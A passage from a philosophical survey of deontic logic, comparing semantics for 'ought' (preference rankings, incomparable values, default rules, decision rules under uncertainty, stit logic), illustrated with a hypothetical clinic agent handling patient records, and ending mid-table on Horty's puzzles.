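A newer suggestion in the same chapter is to restrict which equivalent sentences may replace each other. One may exchange p ∧ q for q ∧ p, but not w ∧ ¬w for q ∧ w ∧ ¬w. This blocks the explosion at its third step while keeping agglomeration and the original formula for inheritance. It also blocks Alf Ross's inference. Of the modal systems Goble compares, only those of this kind pass every test, but they have no semantics yet. A ranking of worlds is unlikely to supply one, because logically equivalent sentences are true in exactly the same worlds. *Semantics for more plausible deontic logics* reaches a related conclusion. To avoid the paradoxes, it proposes giving up the idea that what is obligatory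 is what holds throughout some set of worlds, and starting from the principle that whatever is better than something permitted is itself permitted. It leaves open which kind of preference relation would serve best.

### Completeness, ties and incomparable worlds

In both Marcus's twins case and Sartre's student case, neither option is better, but for different reasons. The twins' claims are equal. The student's duties to his country and his mother are so different that it is hard to say that they weigh the same or that either weighs more.

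Two options are incomparable rather than tied if a small improvement to one leaves the choice as open as before. If saving the first twin would also save the family dog, the rescuer ought to save that twin, because any extra reason breaks a tie. But if the student learned that the army food was slightly better than he had thought, this would hardly settle whether he should enlist.

For the doctor, suppose that one world contains a warning, that another contains secrecy, and that both are better than a third in which the doctor gossips about the patient and never tells the partner. The truth conditions agree about a tie but not about incomparability:

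| Ought p is true if... | Warning and secrecy tie | Warning and secrecy are incomparable |
|---|---|---|
| p holds in every world that no other world is better than | Do one or the other | Do one or the other |
| p holds in every world at least as good as all others | Do one or the other | Everything is obligatory |
| Some p-world is better than every world without p | Do one or the other | Do one or the other |
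| For some p-world, no world without p is at least as good | Do one or the other | Both duties hold |

The last two conditions, "better than every rival" and "no rival is at least as good", are the two forms of the comparison rule. They are equivalent on a complete ranking, but on an incomplete one the choice between them determines whether the logic contains dilemmas. In his 1972 system, van Fraassen assumed that all values lie on a single line, so the difference couldn't appear.

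Innala treats Sartre's student like the doctor with two duties. If one can't tell which option is better, "perhaps even because of incommensurable values", the options count as equal, and the student has a single disjunctive duty, to enlist or stay at home. Many philosophers give this reply. It means that the student doesn't have to do the impossible, but it also implies that he can fulfil his duty completely. Someone who believes in moral dilemmas will think that he still owes something to whomever he lets down.

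Treating incomparable options as equal can also create a duty when another option is removed. Suppose the doctor can keep the secret but offer the partner a free check-up that might reveal the infection. This is better than secrecy without a check-up, but suppose it is neither better nor worse than a warning. If the check-up and the warning are equal, a warning must be better than secrecy without a check-up, so the doctor has a duty to warn the partner once the clinic cancels its free check-ups. If they are incomparable, no such duty follows, and the doctor's choice can remain as hard as before.

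The same example separates system G from its weaker relatives. It ought to be that the doctor warns the partner or offers a check-up, and it is permitted that the doctor offers no check-up. G's characteristic law, (P(q/p) ∧ O(r/p)) → O(r/p ∧ q), then implies that the doctor ought to warn the partner, given that the doctor offers no check-up. Anyone who thinks the values are incomparable has reason to reject that law.

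Innala's reply doesn't need the options to be equal. In the first row of the table, the student has the same disjunctive duty under an incomplete ranking. So one can accept incomparable values and still reject dilemmas, as long as one uses a logic weaker than G. AI research already uses incomplete rankings. In *A Preference-Based Approach to Defeasible Deontic Inference*, Delgrande (2020) starts from a set of rules and derives a ranking that may leave some outcomes unordered.

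### Several rankings at once

The simplest logic that allows dilemmas is P. It keeps inheritance, makes logical truths obligatory and contradictions never obligatory, and leaves out both D and agglomeration. A dilemma in P doesn't make everything obligatory, but P can't derive Smith's duty. It also doesn't explain the twins case, because the twins' claims are equal and a tie on a single ranking produces only a disjunctive duty.

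*Multiplex semantics for deontic logic* traces conflicts to two sources, which are disagreement between normative standards and incoherence within a single standard. An incomplete ranking can represent the incoherent standard. For disagreements, Goble (2004), in *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part II*, gives each standard its own ranking and distinguishes two kinds of "ought":

- In the indefinite sense, p ought to be if at least one standard requires it.
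- In the core sense, p ought to be if every standard requires it.

Suppose a public-health code requires the doctor to warn the partner, and a confidentiality code forbids it. Both codes require a written record of the decision. In the indefinite sense, the doctor ought to warn the partner and also ought not to. In the core sense, the doctor ought to write the record but has no duty either to warn the partner or not to.

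If each ranking is complete and transitive, the core "ought" obeys all the laws of SDL, while the indefinite "ought" obeys only P. A further law connects the two. For example, if every standard requires that a doctor who warns a partner also inform the patient, and some standard requires that the doctor warn the partner, then some standard requires that the doctor inform the patient. If rankings may be incomplete, this law fails, and even the core "ought" can contain conflicts.

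One can also rank the standards themselves. Goble then counts duty A as at least as binding as duty B if, for every standard that requires B, some standard ranked at least as high requires A. A clinic that ranks the public-health code above its confidentiality code can record that the duty to warn is more binding than the duty of confidentiality, while still recognizing both duties.

This suits an organisation whose norms come from several authorities, but it doesn't support the inference that such an organisation wants a common language for. The law requires the agent to encrypt or delete the record, and the clinic's rules forbid deletion. Neither standard by itself requires encryption, so the agent has no duty to encrypt in either sense. Labelling each "ought" with its source has the same problem. The twins example also remains difficult, because Marcus designed it so that both duties come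 from a single principle. A designer could give each twin a separate ranking, but the two rankings would not come from separate authorities.

### Horty's default rules

Horty reads norms as default rules, which apply unless something prevents it. To find what an agent ought to do, one forms the largest sets of norms that the agent could obey together and works out what each set implies. Priorities among the norms can narrow the choice of sets. The handbook chapter describes two accounts of conflict that follow from this. On the first, p ought to be the case if at least one of the sets implies it, so the doctor has both duties. The second requires every set to imply p, which gives the doctor the disjunctive duty.

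No set contains both of the doctor's norms, and none implies that the doctor ought to sell the record, so the conflict does not make everything obligatory on either account. The duty to encrypt also follows, as it should. The agent can obey "encrypt or delete" and "do not delete" together, so both norms belong to the same set, which implies that the agent encrypts the record.

Horty's "some" account validates only the formulas of P, so it doesn't add a law between agglomeration and its absence. The duty to encrypt follows from the two norms, but it doesn't follow from the sentences "the agent ought to encrypt or delete" and "the agent ought not to delete" alone. Those sentences could be true because of norms that the agent can't obey together. Van Fraassen wondered in 1973 whether one could state the logic in terms of "ought" alone or would need to "talk directly about the imperatives as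 well". On Horty's account, one does need to.

The verdicts therefore depend on how people divide up their norms. If the law is written as one norm, "notify the patient and either encrypt or delete the record", and the clinic's rules as another, "neither notify the patient nor delete the record", each norm forms a set of its own and the duty to encrypt disappears. If the designer splits both at "and" or "nor", there are four norms. One set then contains the duty to notify and the other contains its opposite, but both contain "encrypt or delete" and "do not delete", so the agent ought to encrypt under either set.

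### Laws that a cautious norm language could drop

| Law | What produces it | Who has to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| No conflicts: Op → ¬O¬p | A best world exists, or the ranking is complete | People who think that two incompatible duties can both hold |
| Agglomeration: (Op ∧ Oq) → O(p ∧ q) | One set of best worlds, or a complete and transitive ranking | Believers in dilemmas who accept that "ought" implies "can"; actualists |
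| Inheritance: O(p ∧ q) → Op | Every world with p ∧ q is a world with p | Actualists, including standard consequentialists |
| Completeness, which with transitivity gives (P(q/p) ∧ O(r/p)) → O(r/p ∧ q) | The ranking compares every pair of worlds | People who think that some values are incomparable |

Completeness and the ban on conflicts are the easiest laws to drop, since a party that believes in either can add it to its own part of the code. A party adds completeness by filling the gaps in its own ranking.

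To tolerate conflicts and keep inheritance, the language must also give up unrestricted agglomeration. The agent still needs to combine norms from different sources, though. The safest way is to combine the written norms themselves, in sets that the agent could obey together, and only then derive their consequences. For this to work well, people should write their norms in small pieces.

Inheritance is harder to give up, because without it a duty to do two things no longer implies a duty to do either one. A cautious language could keep inheritance and record the norm behind each derived duty. An actualist could then see that "the guest ought to accept" is only part of "the guest ought to accept and behave", and not let a guest who won't behave act on that part alone.

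## How a decision rule enters when the agent lacks information

A possible world settles every fact, including facts the agent doesn't know. If the clinic's agent is unsure whether a caller is the patient's doctor, a ranking of possible worlds doesn't by itself determine what the agent ought to do. Somebody has to add a decision rule, which is a rule for choosing an action given values and limited information.

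Cariani discusses a case called Rescue. You are the only rescuer available after a natural disaster, and before you set out you may take one of two pills. If you have the red gene, the red pill gives you extra energy and the blue pill makes you faint. If you have the blue gene, the effects are reversed. Nobody knows which gene you have, there is no time to find out, and the two are equally likely.

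| Option | People saved if you have the red gene | People saved if you have the blue gene |
|---|---|---|
| Take the red pill | 10 | 0 |
| Take the blue pill | 0 | 10 |
| Refuse both | 9 | 9 |

Three sentences seem true together:

1. You ought to refuse the pills.
2. If you have the red gene, you ought to take the red pill.
3. If you have the blue gene, you ought to take the blue pill.

Suppose we rank worlds by the number of people saved. In the best worlds you save ten people, because you took the pill that happens to match your gene. The best-worlds rule therefore makes "you ought to take one of the pills" true and the first sentence false.

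Two well-known decision rules give the right answer, which is to refuse. Expected value weights each outcome by its probability, so each pill is worth 5 and refusing is worth 9. The worst-case rule, also called maximin, compares the worst outcome of each option, which is 0 for each pill and 9 for refusing.

Suppose new evidence raises the chance that you have the red gene to 0.95. The red pill is then worth 9.5, the blue pill 0.5 and refusing still 9, so expected value favours the red pill. (Cariani's own variant uses 0.99, but expected value favours the red pill at any probability above 0.9.) The worst-case rule still favours refusing, because if you take a pill you might faint and save nobody. People who follow these two rules can agree on the probabilities and on how good each outcome is. They disagree about whether to risk nine lives to save a tenth, which is surely a moral question.

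### Why no fixed ranking works

Ranking worlds by the expected value of what you do in them makes the first sentence true, because the worlds where you refuse come first. But those worlds also come first among the worlds where you have the red gene, so the second sentence is false.

No other ranking makes all three sentences true either. If the first sentence is true, you refuse in all the best worlds. If you have the red gene in one of these worlds, it is also one of the best red-gene worlds, and since you refuse in it, the second sentence is false. If you have the blue gene in it, the third sentence is false for the same reason. The unwanted conclusion that there ought not to be a court order also arose because a condition can remove worlds from a ranking but can't reorder the ones that remain.

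In *Deontic Modals Without Decision Theory*, Carr gives two reasons to doubt that the second sentence is short for "if you have the red gene and know it, you ought to take the red pill". First, the sentence still seems true when everyone knows you won't find out in time. Second, people don't generally understand conditionals this way. Someone whose partner may be planning a surprise party can sensibly say, "If my partner is planning a party, I should avoid finding out", but adding "and I know it" to the condition makes the advice absurd.

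The recent debate began with Kolodny and MacFarlane's *Ifs and Oughts* (2010), which uses an older example with the same numbers. Floodwater threatens ten miners, who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B. You can block one shaft, which saves everyone if you choose correctly and nobody if you don't. If you block neither, one miner drowns. Kolodny and MacFarlane think you should block neither on most reasonable consequentialist, deontological and virtue theories, though perhaps not on some extreme views.

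Philosophers often distinguish an objective "ought", which depends on all the facts, from a subjective one, which depends on what the agent knows. The first sentence would then be subjective and the other two objective. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that this distinction fails to make sense of advice. If you say "I ought to block neither shaft" and someone who knows where the miners are replies "No, you ought to block shaft A", you seem to disagree, but on this reading you would be talking about different things. An adviser who didn't know where the miners were but knew more than you about the flow of the water would need yet another sense of "ought".

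Silk (2014), in *Evidence Sensitivity in Weak Necessity Deontic Modals*, points out that the standard semantics seems to assume the moral view that what people ought to do depends only on the norms in force and the facts, known or unknown. Some moral philosophers have defended this view, but those who reject it also need a way to state their norms.

### Letting the best worlds depend on information

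Kolodny and MacFarlane's solution uses an information state, i, the set of worlds compatible with the available information. A selection function, d, picks out the ideal worlds relative to that state. "Ought p" is true when p holds in every world in d(i). An "if" clause first removes from i the worlds where the condition is false, and d then selects from the worlds that remain.

In Rescue, i contains worlds with each gene, and d selects those where you refuse. When the condition is that you have the red gene, d selects worlds where you take the red pill. All three sentences are true, because a world where you refuse can be ideal relative to the larger set but not relative to the smaller one.

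The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz shows that "ought" can still be about the best worlds when the agent lacks information. He ranks each world by the expected value, given the available information, of what the agent does in it, and makes a new ranking whenever that information changes.

The solution creates a logical problem. You have either the red gene or the blue gene, so reasoning by cases from the two conditionals would show that either you ought to take the red pill or you ought to take the blue one, which contradicts the first sentence. Kolodny and MacFarlane block this inference by rejecting modus ponens for the ordinary "if", though they argue that most everyday uses of the rule are safe. Willer, in *A Remark on Iffy Oughts*, replies that one can solve the puzzle without rejecting modus ponens. A program can avoid the contradiction with a precaution close to van Fraassen's. It may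 act on a conditional obligation when it knows that the condition holds, but not when it has only assumed the condition in a proof.

Kolodny and MacFarlane's information states contain no probabilities. The same worlds are possible whether the odds are even or 95 per cent, so a change in the odds alone can't change the verdict. They accept this because they think that what people ought to do depends on what they know. A positive test for the red gene, for example, would be new knowledge. Cariani replies that even if they are right, probabilities may still be a better basis for a theory, just as chemistry is useful even if all chemical facts depend on physical ones. People also use probabilities in the conditions of norms. A clinic might well want the rule "if the caller is probably an impostor, the agent ought to refuse".

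Carr objects that this semantics is too weak because nothing in it determines d. It shows that the three sentences are consistent but doesn't predict which of them are true. A designer would have to specify the ideal worlds separately for every state of information, and the attitude to risk behind those choices would appear nowhere in the code.

### Carr's decision-rule parameter

Carr argues that other accounts have the opposite fault of implicitly building in a decision rule. The best-worlds rule amounts to maximax, which favours whichever option has the best possible outcome. In Rescue, maximax recommends taking either pill, whatever the odds.

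An amendment by Cariani, Stefan Kaufmann and Magdalena Kaufmann compares options by the goals they guarantee. Refusing guarantees that you save nine people, while neither pill guarantees that you save anyone. Given the red gene, the red pill guarantees that you save ten. The amendment makes all three sentences true, but Carr says it builds in the worst-case rule.

In Carr's example, either envelope A or envelope B contains $10 and the other is empty, while envelope C contains $9. The amendment recommends C, which is sensible if A and B are equally likely to hold the $10, but it still recommends C if you are 97 per cent sure that the $10 is in A. It even recommends C if C contains only $1, although choosing between A and B at random is worth $5 on average.

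Carr proposes to keep three things separate:

- the information, s, which consists of the possible worlds and their probabilities
- the value function, v, which gives each world a number
- the decision rule, r

"Ought p" is true when p holds in all the possible worlds where the agent follows the decision rule r, given s and v. An "if" clause changes only s, by removing worlds and updating the probabilities of the rest. If r is expected value, the three sentences about Rescue are all true at even odds, and "you ought to take the red pill" is true at 95 per cent. If r is the worst-case rule, "you ought to refuse" is true in both cases.

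The values must be numbers because a ranking doesn't show how much better one world is than another. Kolodny and MacFarlane illustrate this with the example of driving fast through a blind junction. Whether you ought to slow down depends on whether you might hit another car or only a puddle, even if the probabilities and the ranking of the outcomes are the same in both cases.

A decision rule can also ignore probabilities and values. One of Carr's examples only requires people not to break federal law. A deontologist can therefore use the same notation without claiming to maximise anything, which helps keep the notation neutral between moral theories.

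If a clinic enters two decision rules that disagree, Carr's method treats the worlds that satisfy only one of them as incomparable. If the rules are expected value and the worst-case rule, an agent facing Rescue at 95 per cent ought to take the red pill or refuse. To settle which, the clinic would still have to decide which rule takes priority.

### Whether the best-worlds rule favours gamblers

By Cariani's standard, showing that a truth condition is biased requires identifying a theory it excludes, so its form alone can't establish Carr's charge of maximax. Schwarz's method supports this, since it selects the best worlds and still recommends refusing the pills. Charlow also doubts the charge. A ranking may put a good outcome reached by luck below a slightly worse one reached by good judgment.

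But another version of the objection to a fixed ranking still holds. Expected value and the worst-case rule are both coherent, and both support all three sentences about Rescue, but no fixed ranking makes the three sentences true together. So a fixed ranking fails Cariani's own test, even if it doesn't specifically favour gamblers.

### The case for building in expected value

The linguist Daniel Lassiter would rather build a decision theory into the meaning of "ought" than leave it open. On this view, the expected value of p is the average value of the worlds where p is true, weighted by how likely each one is given p:

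E(p) = Σ V(w) × P(w | p), summed over the worlds w where p is true

In one version of the theory, "ought p" is true if p has a higher expected value than the alternatives. Any measure of value that suits the conversation can be used, so the theory doesn't require counting only well-being.

Lassiter's evidence comes from comparisons that contain "or". According to *Modality, Scale Structure, and Scalar Reasoning*, "more likely" behaves like "heavier" and "better" behaves like "hotter", whereas Kratzer's semantics treats "more likely" and "better" alike. Two suitcases together weigh at least as much as either one, and "rain or snow" is at least as likely as "rain". But a mixture of hot and cold water has a temperature between the two, and expected value also lies in between. In Rescue at 95 per cent, "take the red pill or refuse" has a value between 9 and 9.5, depending on how likely you are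 to do each.

This is good evidence that "better" involves some kind of averaging, but weaker evidence that "ought" does, because someone can agree that the red pill has the better average and still think you ought not to gamble. Lassiter also relies on the comparison between "ought" and "water" that Charlow rejected.

### Cariani's objections to expected value

Cariani's main objection uses the example of John, who follows the worst-case rule and thinks everyone should. John thinks you should refuse the pills even when you almost certainly have the red gene. A defender of Lassiter's view could try to explain this by saying John's values already include his dislike of risk.

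To block this reply, Cariani removes the option of refusing. Someone is going to force a pill on you, and you can only choose which one. At even odds John has no preference, and at 95 per cent he still has none, since either pill might leave you saving nobody. Let a be the value John gives to saving ten people and b the value he gives to saving none. At 95 per cent the values of the two pills are:

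- red: 0.95a + 0.05b
- blue: 0.05a + 0.95b

These are equal only if a = b, which would mean that John doesn't care whether ten people live or die. According to Cariani, a value function that also depends on whether you were certain of your gene wrongly implies that John rejects "if you have the red gene, you should take the red pill".

Expected value can also fail to identify what an agent ought to do when the agent has no unusual attitude to risk. Suppose Zara throws an infinitely fine dart at a random point on the line between 0 and 1. If Jeff raises his right hand, he wins $1 million if the dart lands exactly on π/4. If he raises his left hand, he wins nothing. The chance of hitting any exact point is zero, so both options have an expected value of zero. But Jeff should raise his right hand, because he might win and can't lose anything. Cariani adds that nobody has settled whether expected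 value is the right guide to lifelong plans or collective decisions, so it would be premature to make it part of what "ought" means.

### Replacing the rule with a list of tests

Cariani's own semantics keeps the probabilities but has no separate decision rule. It ranks options by a list of tests, and one option is at least as good as another if it passes every test that the other passes. "Ought p" is true when p holds throughout the best options. For Rescue, Cariani suggests two tests:

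- It is at least 90 per cent likely that nine people are saved.
- It is at least 80 per cent likely that ten people are saved.

Saving ten people also counts as saving nine. At even odds, refusing passes the first test and both pills fail both tests, so you ought to refuse. Given the red gene, the red pill passes both tests. It also passes both when the chance of the red gene is 0.95, so you ought to take it. If both tests instead require a guarantee, you ought to refuse even at 0.95, as John thinks. John and his opponents can therefore use the same truth condition.

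The tests have to be chosen with care. At 85 per cent, the red pill passes only the second test and refusing passes only the first, so neither counts as better and you may do either. But refusing has the higher expected value, since it saves 9 lives on average and the red pill saves 8.5. A longer list of tests can match expected value exactly if it has one test for each possible average number of lives saved.

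Tests of this kind are useful for prohibitions. Suppose the clinic absolutely forbids its agent to disclose records to impostors. No identity check is perfect, so if the agent follows the worst-case rule and counts this breach as the worst possible outcome, it can never disclose a record. Maximizing expected value gives the same result if the breach counts as infinitely bad. If the breach is only finitely bad, a large enough benefit can justify disclosing a record to a probable impostor. The clinic presumably wants neither result, so it can write two tests. The first is that the risk of disclosure to an impostor is below one in a thousand, and the second is that the risk is below this level and the caller gets the record. Refusing then ranks above any disclosure that fails the first test, but below any disclosure that passes both. Someone still has to choose the risk threshold, and moral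 theories that forbid such disclosures rarely supply one.

### Dominance, encryption and the urn

Perhaps a notation could at least include the principles that all sensible decision rules share. The obvious candidate is dominance, the principle that you ought to choose an option if it is better however the facts turn out. In terms of conditional obligation, if you ought to do something given p, and also given not-p, then you ought to do it. The best-worlds rule makes this inference valid, since p is either true or false in each of the best worlds.

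Charlow argues that the principle is false when stated this loosely. Someone who enjoys smoking might as well smoke if they are going to get cancer, and the same is true if they aren't. It doesn't follow that they ought to smoke, because smoking makes cancer more likely.

The clinic faces the same problem with encryption. Suppose encrypting a record costs 1 unit, a leak costs 100, and encryption reduces the chance of a leak from 10 per cent to 1 per cent.

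| Option | No leak | Leak | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt | −1 | −101 | −2 |
| Don't encrypt | 0 | −100 | −10 |

The clinic obviously ought to encrypt the record. But in the best world the record is unencrypted and does not leak, so under the best-worlds rule the clinic ought not to encrypt it. The worst-case rule gives the same result, because the worst outcome is −100 without encryption and −101 with it. A designer who avoided expected value in order to be cautious would therefore get an agent that never encrypts anything.

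The usual remedy is to apply dominance only when the facts in question are independent of the choice. Decision theorists disagree about what independence means. Some require only that the choice doesn't cause the facts, while others require that it isn't even evidence about them.

Savage's sure-thing principle is another attempt to make dominance precise, and it is controversial too, because it rules out the popular bets on the urn: red over black, but "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". A third of the balls are red. Let b be the probability of drawing a black ball:

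- Red wins with probability 1/3 and black with probability b, so the first preference requires b < 1/3.
- "Black or yellow" wins with probability 2/3 and "red or yellow" with probability 1 − b, so the second requires b > 1/3.

No value of b satisfies both conditions, so maximising expected winnings can't produce the popular pair of choices. Choosing the bet with the higher minimum chance of winning can. This rule picks red over black, because the minimum chances are 1/3 and 0, and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", because they are 2/3 and 1/3.

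Charlow argues that Kratzer's semantics also builds in the sure-thing principle. One could reply that a person who dislikes unknown odds should add "avoid unknown odds" to the list of ideals. Charlow answers that this replaces the original problem with one that has different outcomes. For a designer, it may not matter whether the specification records this dislike as a value or as part of the decision rule, as long as it is recorded somewhere.

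Like Carr, Charlow therefore makes the decision theory a parameter. An inference is then valid relative to a decision theory if, whenever its premises are true according to that theory, its conclusion is too. The popular choices about the urn are consistent under some theories and not others, so they can be explained without assuming that anyone misunderstands "ought". An auditor could use this relative notion of validity to find out which of the agent's conclusions depend on its attitude to risk.

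Charlow doubts that ordinary conversation could supply Carr's parameter, because speakers seldom mention a decision rule and hearers often couldn't guess which one the speaker has in mind. A written specification avoids this problem because its designer can name the rule.

### Deontic Action Model Logic

*From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) follows Lassiter and builds expected value into a multi-agent logic called Deontic Action Model Logic. Each world has a desirability, given as a natural number. An action's expected deontic value is the average desirability of the worlds the agent would consider possible after it. An agent ought to perform an action, under a condition φ, if φ holds after the action and no available action has a higher expected deontic value. In the miners example, blocking either shaft has a value of 5 and blocking neither has a value of 9, so the agent ought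 to block neither.

Cignarale also uses the logic to derive a duty to share information. Alice has to choose a drug for a patient. The first almost always works, but it is useless if the patient has a certain allergy. The second works 40 per cent of the time either way. Alice doesn't know about the allergy, so for her the first drug has a value of 50 and the second 40. Her colleague Bethany knows that the patient is allergic, so for her the values are 0 and 40. If Bethany tells Alice, Alice ought to choose the second drug, and the logic implies that Bethany ought to tell her.

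The value of 50 comes from the assumption that all possible worlds are equally likely. Under this model, Alice ought to choose the second drug if it works 60 per cent of the time. But if only one patient in a hundred has the allergy, the first drug has about a 99 per cent chance of working. A designer can correct for this by including 99 worlds without the allergy for every world with it, but could easily overlook that the number of worlds expresses a judgment about probability. Cignarale plans to add explicit probabilities later.

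The condition φ has no effect on the expected values, so it doesn't work like an "if" clause in Carr's semantics. At even odds, "given that you have the red gene, you ought to take the red pill" is false, because the red pill's expected value is still 5. The obligation holds only once the agent learns that they have the gene.

Cignarale gives a proof that the logic's axioms are sound and complete, but one axiom is too strong. It says that if the agent can perform an action and that action isn't obligatory under φ, then the action is obligatory under not-φ. If φ is a contradiction, no action is obligatory under it, so every action the agent can perform, including blocking shaft A, is obligatory under a tautology. This contradicts Cignarale's result for the miners. Adding the requirement that no other action has a higher expected value would repair the axiom.

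Ties produce conflicting obligations in this logic. If you must choose between a red pill and a blue pill at even odds, you ought to take the red one and you also ought to take the blue one. Most ranking systems would require only that you take one or the other. The conflicting obligations may please people who think the rescuer of Marcus's twins has two duties, but they also arise in trivial choices, such as which of two identical forms to use.

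The logic also assigns each world the same desirability for every agent. On the usual view, constraints need agent-relative rankings, so the logic can't forbid agent B to leak five records while also forbidding agent A to leak one record to stop B. Cignarale leaves to future work both values that differ between agents and attitudes to risk other than averaging.

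## Obligations that attach to an agent's choices

Cignarale's logic attaches obligations to actions, whereas the ranking systems attach them to sentences about the world. In those systems, "it ought to be that the record stays private" does not oblige any particular agent to act. One repair is to mention the agent in the sentence, so that the clinic's agent ought to keep the record private if it ought to be that the agent keeps the record private. John Horty's objection is the gambling problem, which Ramírez Abarca (2023) retells in *Logics of Responsibility*.

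Nikolai can keep his 5 roubles or stake them on a bet whose result he can't influence. If he wins, he has 10 roubles, and if he loses, he has nothing. Suppose we rank the possible futures by how much money he ends up with. He bets and wins in the best one, so under the best-worlds rule it ought to be that Nikolai bets. It doesn't follow that Nikolai ought to bet, because he can't choose to win, and betting may lead to the worst future.

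### Choices as sets of futures

Horty's account of what agents ought to do uses stit logic, a logic of agency built on the phrase "the agent sees to it that". Its models are trees of moments that branch only towards the future. A history is one complete path through the tree. Sentences are true or false at a moment on a history, since "the agent will notify the patient" may be true on one history and false on another.

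Each choice open to an agent at a moment corresponds to a group of the histories through that moment, and each history belongs to exactly one group. By acting, the agent narrows the future to one group but cannot control which history within it comes about. The group for Nikolai's bet contains both winning and losing histories.

An agent sees to it that p when p is true on every history in the group the agent chooses. If Nikolai bets and wins, he sees to it that he bets, but he doesn't see to it that he has 10 roubles, since he might have made the same choice and lost. By this definition, agents also see to everything that is settled, meaning true on every history through the moment, including yesterday's weather. Stit logicians therefore often use a "deliberative" version that also requires p not to be settled.

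In these models, an agent also can't choose now between histories that divide only later. When several agents choose at the same moment, every combination of their choices is possible, a condition called the independence of agents.

### Horty's dominance rule

Horty's rule has four steps:

1. Give every history a number for how good it is. The number doesn't have to reflect anybody's preferences, and Horty leaves open where it comes from.
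2. List every combination of choices that the other agents might make at the moment. Each combination is called a state.
3. Compare the agent's choices state by state. One choice weakly dominates another if, in every state, each of its histories is at least as good as each history of the other choice. It strongly dominates the other choice if the other doesn't also weakly dominate it.
4. Discard every choice that another one strongly dominates. The agent ought to see to it that p if all the remaining choices guarantee p.

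The last step assumes the agent has finitely many choices. Horty's full definition also covers cases where choices get better without end, using a condition similar to the comparison rule for worlds.

In the gambling problem, Nikolai is the only agent, so there is only one state. Betting leads to 10 or 0 and keeping the money leads to 5, so neither choice dominates the other. Nikolai therefore has no duty to bet and no duty to keep his money.

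Ramírez Abarca gives an example with two agents. Nikolai and Dolokhov each place a coin on a table, heads up or tails up, without knowing what the other is doing. The house then pays them the following number of roubles:

| | Dolokhov: heads | Dolokhov: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Nikolai: heads | 10 | 5 |
| Nikolai: tails | 9 | 4 |

Nikolai and Dolokhov get one rouble more if Nikolai chooses heads, whatever Dolokhov does, so Nikolai ought to choose heads. They get five more if Dolokhov chooses heads, whatever Nikolai does, so Dolokhov ought to choose heads too. Each man's options have to be compared separately for each state, which here is the other man's choice. Without the states, Nikolai's heads would lead to 10 or 5 roubles and his tails to 9 or 4. Neither choice would dominate, because the worse result of heads (5) is less than the better result of tails (9).

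### What a cautious agent would reject

Dominance is hard to satisfy, so the rule yields few duties. Suppose an attacker may or may not try to steal a record from the clinic. Encrypting the record lowers the value of the outcome by 1 unit and stops any attack, while the theft of an unencrypted record lowers it by 100.

| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt | −1 | −1 |
| Don't encrypt | −100 | 0 |

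If there is no attack, the clinic does slightly better without encryption, so encrypting doesn't dominate and the agent has no duty to encrypt. The agent would have that duty under the worst-case rule, and also under a rule of maximising expected value unless an attack is very unlikely.

Changing the values doesn't really answer this objection. The rule uses only the order of the values, so the verdict is the same even if a theft costs a million. For the same reason, no rescaling to reflect risk aversion can give Nikolai a duty to keep his money. A designer would have to reverse part of the order, for instance by ranking the history with no encryption and no attack below the histories with encryption, although the clinic loses nothing in that history. The agent would then have a duty to encrypt, however small the chance of an attack.

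### What a deontologist would reject

Deontologists object to deriving duties from the value of futures at all. Van Berkel and Lyon (2019), in *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic*, help answer this objection by describing models without values. These models mark some of each agent's choices at each moment as ideal, and the agent ought to see to whatever all its ideal choices guarantee. Van Berkel and Lyon prove that exactly the same formulas are valid in these models as in models with values and Horty's dominance rule. They also give a complete set of axioms for the logic but leave open whether it is decidable, that is, whether a program could always determine if a formula is valid.

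Their proof turns any model without values into one that has values and makes the same sentences true. One simple way to assign the values is to count how many agents make an ideal choice at that moment. An agent that switches to an ideal choice then raises the total by one, whatever the others do, so its ideal choices dominate the rest. A deontologist can therefore start with a list of duties and work out suitable values afterwards.

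These values are the same for every agent, which is surprising because a constraint against leaking seemed to require agent-relative rankings. But Brown let agents A and B face the same two worlds, one in which A leaks and one in which B leaks. Horty's rule never compares those two outcomes when A and B choose at the same moment, because it holds B's choice fixed while comparing A's options and holds A's choice fixed while comparing B's.

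The result also makes it less odd that Bringsjord and colleagues chose Horty's "utilitarian" logic for robots meant to serve any moral theory. The laws of that logic don't depend on the utilities. But values of this kind only restate the duties, like the uninformative rankings that Dietrich and List criticise.

The values in this proof can also change from moment to moment along a single history, whereas Horty gives each history one fixed value. If a designer uses fixed values and assigns 1 to histories of full compliance and 0 to all others, the agent has no duties left after one breach. Zimmerman's simplest ranking for Kant's theory has the same result.

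With several agents, using only the values 0 and 1 causes more trouble. Van Berkel and Lyon consider two agents with two choices each, where both have a duty that they could break. There are only three possible patterns:

- After either agent complies, no later duty can be broken.
- After either agent breaks its duty, no later duty can be broken.
- Later duties can be broken only if exactly one of the two agents has complied.

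All three rule out contrary-to-duty obligations in situations where people would expect them.

### What remains without the values

Using even the models without values commits a designer to some moral claims. Every agent in them has at least one ideal choice at every moment, so no agent faces a dilemma. The stit "ought" also obeys agglomeration and inheritance. Independence then rules out conflicts between the duties of different agents. Suppose the clinic's agent ought to see to it that a record stays private, and an insurer's agent ought to see to it that the record becomes public. In this logic, "ought" implies "can", so each agent has a choice that guarantees its result. By independence, they could make both choices at once, and the record would be both private and public. The two duties are therefore inconsistent. A designer who thinks that opposing parties can have such duties has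 to rewrite them as duties to try.

Independence also restricts how a designer may describe a situation. Two agents can't both book the last free appointment, so "book the appointment" can't be a choice for both at the same moment. The designer has to replace it with "request the appointment" or let one agent go first. This independence is only causal. Decision theorists who also require that one choice give no evidence about another would not apply dominance to two copies of the same program.

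The set of options is also fixed. It contains only what the agent can do at that moment, and the agent's own later choices count as part of the uncertain future. Zimmerman's wedding guest is in the same position as Nikolai. Accepting the invitation might lead to the best future or the worst, so the guest has no duty to accept and no duty to decline. Neither possibilists nor actualists accept this conclusion.

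Verdicts also depend on how specific the options are. Suppose Nikolai bets on a coin that is already on the table, hidden under Dolokhov's hand. If "bet" is a single option, it might win or lose. If the options include "bet heads" and "bet tails", one of them is certain to win, although Nikolai does not know which.

### Horty's three puzzles

Horty used this hidden coin to show that one can't simply add knowledge to the dominance rule. In stit models, an agent knows that p if p is true in every situation that the agent can't distinguish from the actual one. Nikolai can bet heads, bet tails or not bet. The puzzles differ only in the payoffs:

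| Right bet | Wrong bet | No bet | What follows under the dominance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Nikolai knows that he ought to bet |
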